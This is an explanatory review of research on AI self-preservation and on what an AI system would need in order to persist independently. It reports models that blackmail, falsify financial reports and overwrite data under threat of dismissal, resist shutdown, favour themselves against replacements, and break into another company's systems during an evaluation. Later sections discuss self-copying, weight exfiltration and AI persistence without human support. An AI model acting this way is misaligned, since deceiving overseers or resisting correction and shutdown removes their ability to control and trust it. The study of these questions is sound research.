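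The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. The earliest of these scores are weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without this training.

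Tests of other developers' models have continued to find misbehaviour. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, had four models prepare a company's annual reports and told them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model completed the five-year sequence five times. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate, but 31 of the 60 reports for the loss-making years claimed false profits. The models often also overwrote the original data.

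These figures compare good years with bad ones, so they don't isolate the effect of a threat to the model. A model might also falsify a report because it treats pleasing the board as its job. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same losses to a model whose continuation didn't depend on them.

Lu and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model chose between behaving ethically, at the risk of being shut down, and harming people to save itself. Each of 20 models gave two answers, a "superficial thought" for users to read and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 were 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, and it refused to answer about a third of the time.

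In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system changed with the role it was given. They gave each model the test scores of an installed system and of a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it recommended keeping the installed system when it played that system, and switching when it played the candidate.

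A model that chose at random would argue for itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time, and against itself in both roles equally often. The 23 models almost never argued against themselves in both roles, but 13 argued for themselves in both more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test of six models, the installed system was more likely to write malicious or insecure code, and the rates still ranged from 31 to 78 per cent.

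A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. In a separate test using real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

### Five explanations

At least five explanations could account for such behaviour, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Survival is a means to the assigned task | The model stops protecting itself when survival no longer helps with the task |
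| The model imitates human or fictional characters | Its behaviour changes with its name, its role and the style of the scenario |
| The instructions are ambiguous or conflict | The behaviour stops when the instructions say what takes priority |
| The model recognises a test | It behaves differently when it takes the scenario to be real |
| Training gave the model a preference for continuing | The behaviour persists through the other changes but depends on how developers trained the model |

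More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a model could learn from stories that AI systems resist replacement, but resist it only when its instructions don't rule that out.

### Removing the conflict

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several of thirteen models sometimes resisted shutdown so they could finish a simple task, in some cases even when explicitly told not to.

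*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, had examined an earlier version of this finding. The models were solving maths problems when they saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, so they couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models also complied fully when the researchers asked them to shut down only after finishing the task.

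We would expect the second result if survival was a means to completing the task. A strong preference for survival would have led to at least some resistance. The study doesn't rule out a weak preference that the instructions outweighed.

Readers disagreed about how reassuring this was. One objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its work is doing what the instrumental argument predicts, and doubted, as Russell does, that people can rule out every such action in advance. One of the investigators replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with its own goal that carries over between conversations, because people can instruct it that shutdown always comes first. The critic answered that a model could work out in every conversation that surviving is useful, with much the same result. They mostly disagree about whether people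 will be able to set a model's goals reliably in words.

When a successor would do the same work at least as well, a model's resistance to replacement is harder to explain as a way to complete its task. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), models in Lynch's study resorted to blackmail even when the replacement had the same goals. The models that Migliarini and colleagues tested also argued against successors with better scores. A model that doubted the scenario's description of its successor could still have an instrumental reason to resist, but that doubt doesn't explain why the same model would trust the same scores when it was the proposed replacement.

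The *Hofstadter-Mobius* paper proposes that training teaches models to comply as a way of managing threats, and that they turn to coercion when compliance won't remove the threat. This would explain why models blackmail even when there is no conflict of goals. Imitation of fiction would explain it too, because characters in thrillers can fight for their lives without a conflict of goals.

### Names, stories and roles

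Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. Training might have rewarded it by accident, the models might have generalised badly from training in other skills, or their safety training might have left a gap. The researchers favour the last explanation because nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. A model acting as an agent with tools may therefore have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it the way such stories usually go.

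Researchers tested whether the character a model plays affects its behavior by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Changing the name doesn't affect whether sabotage is useful, so this is good evidence that the character makes a difference.

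Researchers also trained a base model, which had not yet had any safety training, on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the resulting model misbehaved less in the test scenarios. With more stories, and with documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This fits the imitation explanation but doesn't prove it. The stories may have changed how the model predicts an AI character will behave, or taught it values that make blackmail less likely, whatever would otherwise have caused it.

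Training also worked better when it taught the model why to behave well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people on their ethical dilemmas, did as well as the best of the larger sets. None of those examples was about an AI being shut down, so the training is unlikely to have worked by teaching the model the expected answer in that scenario.

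Imitation may also explain part of what Lu and colleagues found. Their prompt asks for one thought to show to users and another to hide from them, which practically describes a two-faced character. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden thought as the one that guides what a model does, but they didn't show that it does in this test. If hidden answers revealed a model's real motive, one of their models, a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, would be pretending to be worse than it is, because it made the harmful choice in 25.3 per cent of its public answers and only 1.3 per cent of its hidden ones.

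They also identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponds to self-preservation, and found that strengthening or weakening it could change the behaviour. A model with a drive to survive might well have such a pattern, but so might any model that can write convincingly about characters who want to live.

In the replacement test, the models may have favored whichever system they were assigned to be. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues had each model judge the same systems as an outsider. The outsider's verdicts generally agreed with the candidate's, so in the models with the highest rates, the bias came mainly from the installed role. When the candidate was only slightly better, however, gpt-oss-20b, a model they examined closely, mostly sided with the installed system as an outsider. Since reversals were most common at small margins, some of them probably came from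 models overstating the candidate's merits when assigned that role, which isn't self-preservation.

### Whether the model takes the scenario to be real

Most of these scenarios are artificial, and models often notice. If recognising a test always made a model behave better, the measured rates of misbehaviour would be lower limits on the rates in real situations. Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern. The *Hofstadter-Mobius* paper reports that, in Lynch's study, the model blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real.

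In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, and sometimes treated getting past it as the real test. A DeepMind researcher compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume the challenge is to get it anyway. A model that suspects it is being tested may misjudge what the test is for.

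Telling a model that it is in a test has had mixed effects. When Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3-30B this, the self-preservation rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent in the version that reasons before answering, but hardly changed in the other. The drop is uncertain, because the reasoning version's rate when it wasn't told had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

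A more ambitious approach is to change what a model believes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained small models on invented documents so that they would treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as true. On simple questions about facts not in its training, the training raised how often one model acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt from 9 to 86 per cent. Researchers could in principle use this to convince a model that it is not in a test.

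Sutradhar and Roger saw no clear difference when they tried the method on some of the scenarios from Lynch's study. Putting the same statement in the ordinary instructions worked about as well, perhaps because small models already acted as if they believed such instructions. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the models believed statements about their own situation, since a model that only acted as if it believed them would behave the same way.

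Agents can also do serious harm in a test for reasons unrelated to survival. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### What training can add

Developers can train a model to argue for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the AI says it is not alive in the biological sense and explains what people would lose by shutting it down, such as its accumulated context and unfinished work. After this training, a model playing a university help-desk assistant argued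 strongly for its continuation during an account migration, but it didn't refuse to cooperate or deceive anyone. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the AI a personal stake in continuing.

A preference can also appear even when the training text contains none. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and that it would end when no copy of them existed. Other versions learned that they were the running program, the family of related models, their goal or their preferences. Hao and Ho removed any statement that expressed a wish or a value, so no version was taught that ending was bad.

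They then asked each version to approve changes that would end only one of these things. The weights version rejected the deletion of its weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and the running-program version rejected the end of its program 52 points more often. The increase was only 8 points for the goal version. Resistance to the *other* changes fell more often than it rose, so the training had mostly shifted the models' resistance towards changes that would end whatever they now identified as.

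It also changed how they treated copies. The original models hardly ever described an identical system elsewhere as themselves, but the weights version did so 70 per cent of the time. When a maintainer proposed to shut that version down and delete its weights, it agreed in 74 per cent of cases if an identical system would take over, but in only 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. It approved making a copy of itself in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for the original models, even though the copy wouldn't improve any work.

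Migliarini and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect without any training. When they described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the installed system, the non-reasoning Qwen model's self-preservation rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent.

It is unclear why factual statements about identity would lead models to prefer continuing. Probably, the models had already learned from human writing to associate the end of a self with something to avoid, and they learned from the training which self was theirs. If so, imitation and training both contributed. However, the evidence consists of choices between written options, and a model that rejects deletion in that setting might not act to prevent it.

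The experiments show that some models will lie, threaten or disobey in scenarios where their continuation is at stake, and that training can make this much more or less common. They don't establish that any of these models has survival as a final goal. A survival drive would appear across many situations, but much of this behaviour changed when researchers altered a name, a role or a single instruction. The scenarios so far have also made self-preservation unusually easy, because the researchers supplied both the threat and an easy way to escape it. The most direct test would be to observe one model on many ordinary tasks where surviving wouldn't help it do the work and nothing in the text resembled a story about a threatened machine.

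## What a non-biological life form would need to persist

A model that argues against its own deletion could be trying to preserve any of several things. The models that Hao and Ho trained, for example, resisted different changes depending on whether they had learned that they were their weights or a running program. What a machine needs to persist also depends on which of these things we mean by "the machine", whether or not it aims to persist.

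| What persists | What would end it |
|---|---|
| A weight file | Deleting or corrupting every copy |
| A running process with its memories | Stopping the process and losing its saved state |
| A physical machine | Destroying the machine or letting it wear out |
| A lineage of changing copies | Removing every copy that could produce another |

A weight file is the easiest to preserve because it can sit idle for years, like Boden's frozen spore. A lineage can last far longer than any of its members, but it may change so much that the latest copies have little in common with the first, as happened to Spiegelman's RNA.

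### Pausing, restoring and copying

When an animal dies, it stops acting, loses its memories and begins to decay, and nobody can reverse any of this. In a machine, these things can happen separately.

Suppose an agent runs on a server that backs up the agent's state every midnight. If the owner pauses the agent at noon, it stops acting but loses nothing and can later continue from the same step. If the server burns down at noon instead, the owner can restore the backup on another server, and the agent loses twelve hours of memories. If the owner restores the backup while the original is still running, there are two agents with the same memories up to midnight and different ones afterwards. Deleting either one destroys only what it has learned since midnight.

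*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes an engineering answer to the question of which copy of an agent is the real one. It defines a persistent agent as an identity record, a memory, and a body of code, prompts and tools. The agent therefore survives when its language model, server or chat application is replaced. But if its files are copied to two servers, both copies have the same name and history, and both might answer the same email.

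Zhao and Zhao let only one copy of an agent act at a time. Before a move, the old copy stops taking on work and its authority expires. The new copy receives a higher authority number, and the programs it works with reject commands that carry the old number. The researchers moved an established agent between host computers and chat applications, and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. It kept its identity record, memories and list of past tasks, although they don't claim it behaved the same way afterwards. The method also relies on cooperation, since a stray copy with working passwords could go on acting until somebody cancelled those passwords.

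An agent may behave differently even if its files stay the same. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can recall facts about its identity and still fail to act on them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test in which researchers keep the agent's files fixed, change its model, and see which requests it complies with. They conclude that the agent has drifted if changing the model alters its decisions more than reloading the same model does.

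### Which individual would survive

Philosophers have also asked what entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that a language model seems to express. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the main candidates. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation. A particular piece of hardware is a poor candidate too, because parts of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens.

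The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory. On his view, the same entity can continue when a different model takes over the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how these models work. As a model reads or writes each token, it stores internal results that it uses at later steps, and these results contain information that isn't in the visible text. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and this plan influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

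Suppose the conversation moves to another server after the words "His hunger". If the same model runs there, it can reprocess the text and recompute almost exactly the same internal results, including the plan to end the line with "rabbit". A different model would process the same words but form its own plan, perhaps to end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model replaces one possible mind with another.

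Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that even one model's successive steps are connected closely enough to form a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin think he overlooks these stored results. A model can switch from one persona, or stable character, to another within a single conversation, so they also take seriously two views that identify the individual partly by its persona.

If the individual is a virtual instance, it ends with the conversation, even if the weights are kept. If it is a persona that one model adopts in many conversations, it could last as long as somebody kept running the model. An agent that survives a change of model under Zhao and Zhao's definition might contain a series of different minds under Beckmann and Butlin's. The definitions don't conflict, because Zhao and Zhao define which program may carry on the agent's work and make no claims about minds.

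### Energy and materials

A non-biological life form would depend on physical equipment. If the power fails, a running process loses anything it hasn't saved, but stored files and switched-off machines survive. They can't repair or copy anything until the power returns, though, and a lineage that stops copying itself will lose its members one by one.

A shortage of materials takes longer to have an effect. Software can copy itself onto existing computers as long as they have room. Once those computers fill up or start to break, it needs more hardware, and without materials to make it, the software can't grow or even stay the same size.

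### Why repair has to keep up

Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, each of which lasts 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average. A part then fails every 10 hours on average. If the machine needs every part and failures occur at random, it has a 9 per cent chance of running for a day without a failure.

If one of a machine's parts fails every 10 hours, a repairer who takes 5 hours per repair will be busy half the time. One who takes 12 hours will fall further behind every day, and nearly 150 parts will be waiting for repair after a year. A repair robot's parts would fail too. If it has 1,000 parts as durable as the machine's, one will break every 100 hours, so something must also be able to repair the robot.

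Spare capacity can postpone failure. A machine that can work with any 9,000 of its 10,000 parts would run for about 14 months without repair, then stop unless somebody had begun replacing parts.

Large AI systems fail often. Meta reported that its Llama 3 training run, which used up to 16,384 processors, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the stoppages. Software handled nearly all of them, and the run could resume from saved progress, but a data centre still needs technicians to replace broken equipment.

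### Keeping information and copies

Stored information also lasts longer if something checks and repairs it. Suppose three copies of a file each have a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in any year, independently. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that all three will disappear within ten years is about 1 in 1,100. If somebody replaces them at the end of each year, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000, because all three would have to disappear in the same year.

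A lineage whose copies vary has to stay below the error threshold, or it will lose the information that lets it reproduce. It must also replace its losses. Suppose each copy of a program makes another at a rate of 0.2 per year and disappears at a rate of 0.1 per year. The next thing to happen to a copy is then a loss with probability 1/3 and a duplication with probability 2/3. Let q be the probability that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. This happens if the copy disappears first, or if it duplicates first and the lineages of both resulting copies die out, so

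q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solution that applies here is q = 0.5, so a lineage that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, even though copies appear twice as fast as they disappear. If it starts from ten independent copies, all ten lines have to die out, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

If copies disappear as fast as they appear, the lineage will eventually die out, however many copies it starts with. Ten copies that never duplicate would all be gone after 29 years on average.

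These figures assume that copies disappear independently, but ten copies in one company's data centre could all disappear together if the company closed an account. If some event has a 1 per cent chance each year of removing every copy at once, the lineage will last no more than 100 years on average, however large it grows. Where the copies are and who controls the computers may therefore matter more than how many there are.

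### A boundary and the right surroundings

A program's passwords and permissions form a boundary, like a cell's membrane, because they limit who can change its files or use its computing time. Without such controls, an agent might delete its own memories on a stranger's instructions, and a self-copying program might lose resources to others, as happened when parasites evolved in Tierra. Zhao and Zhao's authority numbers also act as a boundary, since they determine which copy's actions count as the agent's.

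A boundary also has to let things in, because no system contains everything it needs. A weight file needs software that can read it and a processor that can run that software. If both go out of use, the file may survive intact but never run again. Hintze compares the box, the software environment that ran the self-copying networks, to the physics and chemistry that a cell relies on. If someone changed the box's rules, a genome that had worked for hundreds of generations might fail at once, even with no copying errors.

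### Closure and the lunar factory

A self-maintaining system's "closure" is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it supplies itself. Engineers have studied closure most thoroughly for factories in space, where deliveries are difficult. In the summer of 1980, a team of engineers and scientists designed a factory on the Moon that could build more factories. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes their plan, which would start with a 100-ton "seed" sent from Earth.

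In the factory Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, mining robots would dig up lunar soil and take it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. One section would make these into parts, and another would assemble the parts into machines. Other robots would melt soil into paving for the factory to stand on. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts, and a central computer would run everything. The seed would be 120 metres across and make 100 tons of its own components a year. Its full description would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a modern phone.

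Making every part is hard because each machine that makes parts has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary show that the final number of parts depends on how many new parts the design needs, on average, to make each part already in it. If the average is 1 or more, the parts list never ends. If it is 0.9, a design that begins with 1,000 parts will end with 1,000/(1 − 0.9), or 10,000. At 0.99, it will end with 100,000. Designers can therefore make a factory much easier to complete by using the same few parts and tools for many purposes.

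The factory must also find enough of every chemical element in its product. Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil it has to process per kilogram of product by dividing an element's share of the product by the share of the soil that can be extracted as that element. Suppose the product is 30 per cent iron, the soil is 10 per cent iron, and the chemical plant recovers half of it. The factory needs 0.3/0.05, or 6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. If the product is also 1 per cent copper but the soil has only 10 parts per million, the factory needs 2,000 kilograms at the same recovery rate.

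If this factory processed only 6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, it would get 0.3 per cent of the copper it needed. With enough of everything else, its closure by mass would be about 99 per cent, but it couldn't wire its motors. A factory with high closure by mass can therefore still lack a material it needs to reproduce.

Earlier studies of space factories that didn't reproduce had estimated a closure of 90 to 96 per cent. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. If a self-copying factory of 100 tons had to import 4 per cent of its mass and the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 of them after ten years. They could not double again without 4,096 tons of imports.

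*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the 1980 team wanted to make all materials and parts on the Moon and generate all the energy there, with no imports. The team removed many rare elements from the design and included a 7-ton plant for making chips. They didn't require the factory to supply all its own information, so people on Earth could still have controlled it by radio. A factory like this could reproduce all its physical parts but still stop if nobody sent it instructions.

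All of this was theoretical, and Freitas and Zachary called their figures crude estimates. They looked for technology that would be conceivable within two decades, but nobody has built such a factory in the 45 years since. Participants in another workshop of the period suggested that a fully autonomous self-copying system could be operating in the asteroid belt by 2040.

Engineers are still working on self-replicating factories. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* proposes a smaller seed of 10 tons that would grow to 100 tons before it reproduced. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls closure of nearly 100 per cent the most critical issue, since the factory has to make all its own parts and the tools for making them.

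### Robots that use other robots as parts

Engineers can make self-reproduction as easy as they like by supplying more complex parts. The NASA report describes a hypothetical robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. It also sets out steps towards a factory that could make anything. The factory would first copy itself from finished parts and subassemblies, later from prepared materials such as metal stock, and eventually from raw materials.

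Real robots are still near the beginning of this series. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University that grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The paper defines a robot as having a metabolism if it takes in only energy and robot parts, and grows without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components.

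The parts are bars 28 centimetres long that can extend to 43, with a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These then combined into one flat shape, which folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster down a gentle slope.

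The robots could also replace a part. A bar whose battery runs low contracts and lets go, so the robot doesn't have to keep carrying it. In the demonstration, a tetrahedron took hold of a spare bar, dropped the "dead" one, rolled into position and picked up the replacement. The new bar had its own charged battery, so the robot gained energy as well as material.

In another experiment, a tetrahedron lifted a flat arrangement of bars through a slot so that the bars could form a second tetrahedron. This was the closest the robots came to reproducing, and it worked in three of the last ten attempts. Each time, the new robot was made entirely of bars that people had manufactured and charged.

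People also supplied most of the information. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting short programmed movements. The researchers made 37 attempts to form a tetrahedron while they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. They succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, the bars formed the flat shape 44 per cent of the time but never formed a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues showed that a robot can repair its body with ordinary parts of other robots, which Elmer and Elsie could not do. However, the bars could not make another bar.

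### What AI systems still get from people

Copying an AI system onto another computer is much like inserting the fuse in NASA's example, because people have already built almost everything the copy needs. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, tested whether language models had the abilities needed to do this by themselves. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread, and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably.

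Late that year, the institute reported that models were improving at such tasks in simplified settings but were still unlikely to succeed in the real world. Models have become much more capable since then, so the list of missing abilities may be out of date.

These tests concern moving between computers that people build, power and repair. The OpenLife agents depended on people even for online accounts and many software repairs. To keep the hardware running without people, agents would need to control power stations, mines, chip factories and their suppliers. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

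Such industries would still depend on people if machines replaced most of their workers. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese factory, planned for 1980, in which robots would make other robots. It was to have about 100 supervisors at first, and later less than a tenth of the usual workforce for its output. But if one of the remaining jobs is essential and no machine can do it, the factory will stop when the person who does it leaves.

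Freitas and Zachary point out that the world's industrial economy as a whole can already make all its own machines. It does so with human workers, and nobody knows how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

Losing some supplies would end an AI system much sooner than losing others. A data centre without grid power depends on batteries and generators, and stops when the fuel runs out. Without technicians, faults might build up for months before they became serious. If no new chips arrived, the number of working processors would fall slowly. At the failure rate in the earlier example, more than a third would still work after 11 years, though old equipment tends to fail faster. If a system had secure power and could do without its broken parts, it might therefore keep running for years after chip production ended.

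### Dependence, viruses and hosts

Hintze argues that no organism supplies everything it needs, in response to people who say a language model can't be alive because it isn't self-sustaining and relies on machines and code it didn't make. People need amino acids that their bodies can't produce, and they can't reproduce without a mate. Viruses rely on a host for the machinery that copies them. NASA quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who argued in 1955 that if reproduction meant creating a copy out of nothing, neither machines nor human beings could do it.

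This is a good reply to anyone who thinks life requires complete self-sufficiency. It works less well against Maturana and Varela's definition, because a bacterium takes in food but makes its own parts, whereas a language model doesn't make its own processor. Viruses don't help Hintze's case, because people who think life requires a self-made body can deny that viruses are alive.

How much a system depends on others affects how easily they can end it, whether or not we call it alive. Smallpox infected only humans, so vaccination could deprive it of hosts, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Influenza also infects birds and pigs, so it would survive even if no human could catch it.

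An AI system that can run only on specialised processors in a few data centres is easier to remove than one that runs on ordinary computers. Hintze thinks current models are so large that one spreading in secret would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change that.

For hosts to end a life form that depends on them, they must be willing as well as able. There are more than a billion cattle in the world, and most depend on farmers who could stop breeding them. They persist because people want milk and beef. An AI system that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on could last a long time in the same way. It wouldn't need to make any of its own parts or have a goal of surviving, because switching it off would harm the people able to do so.
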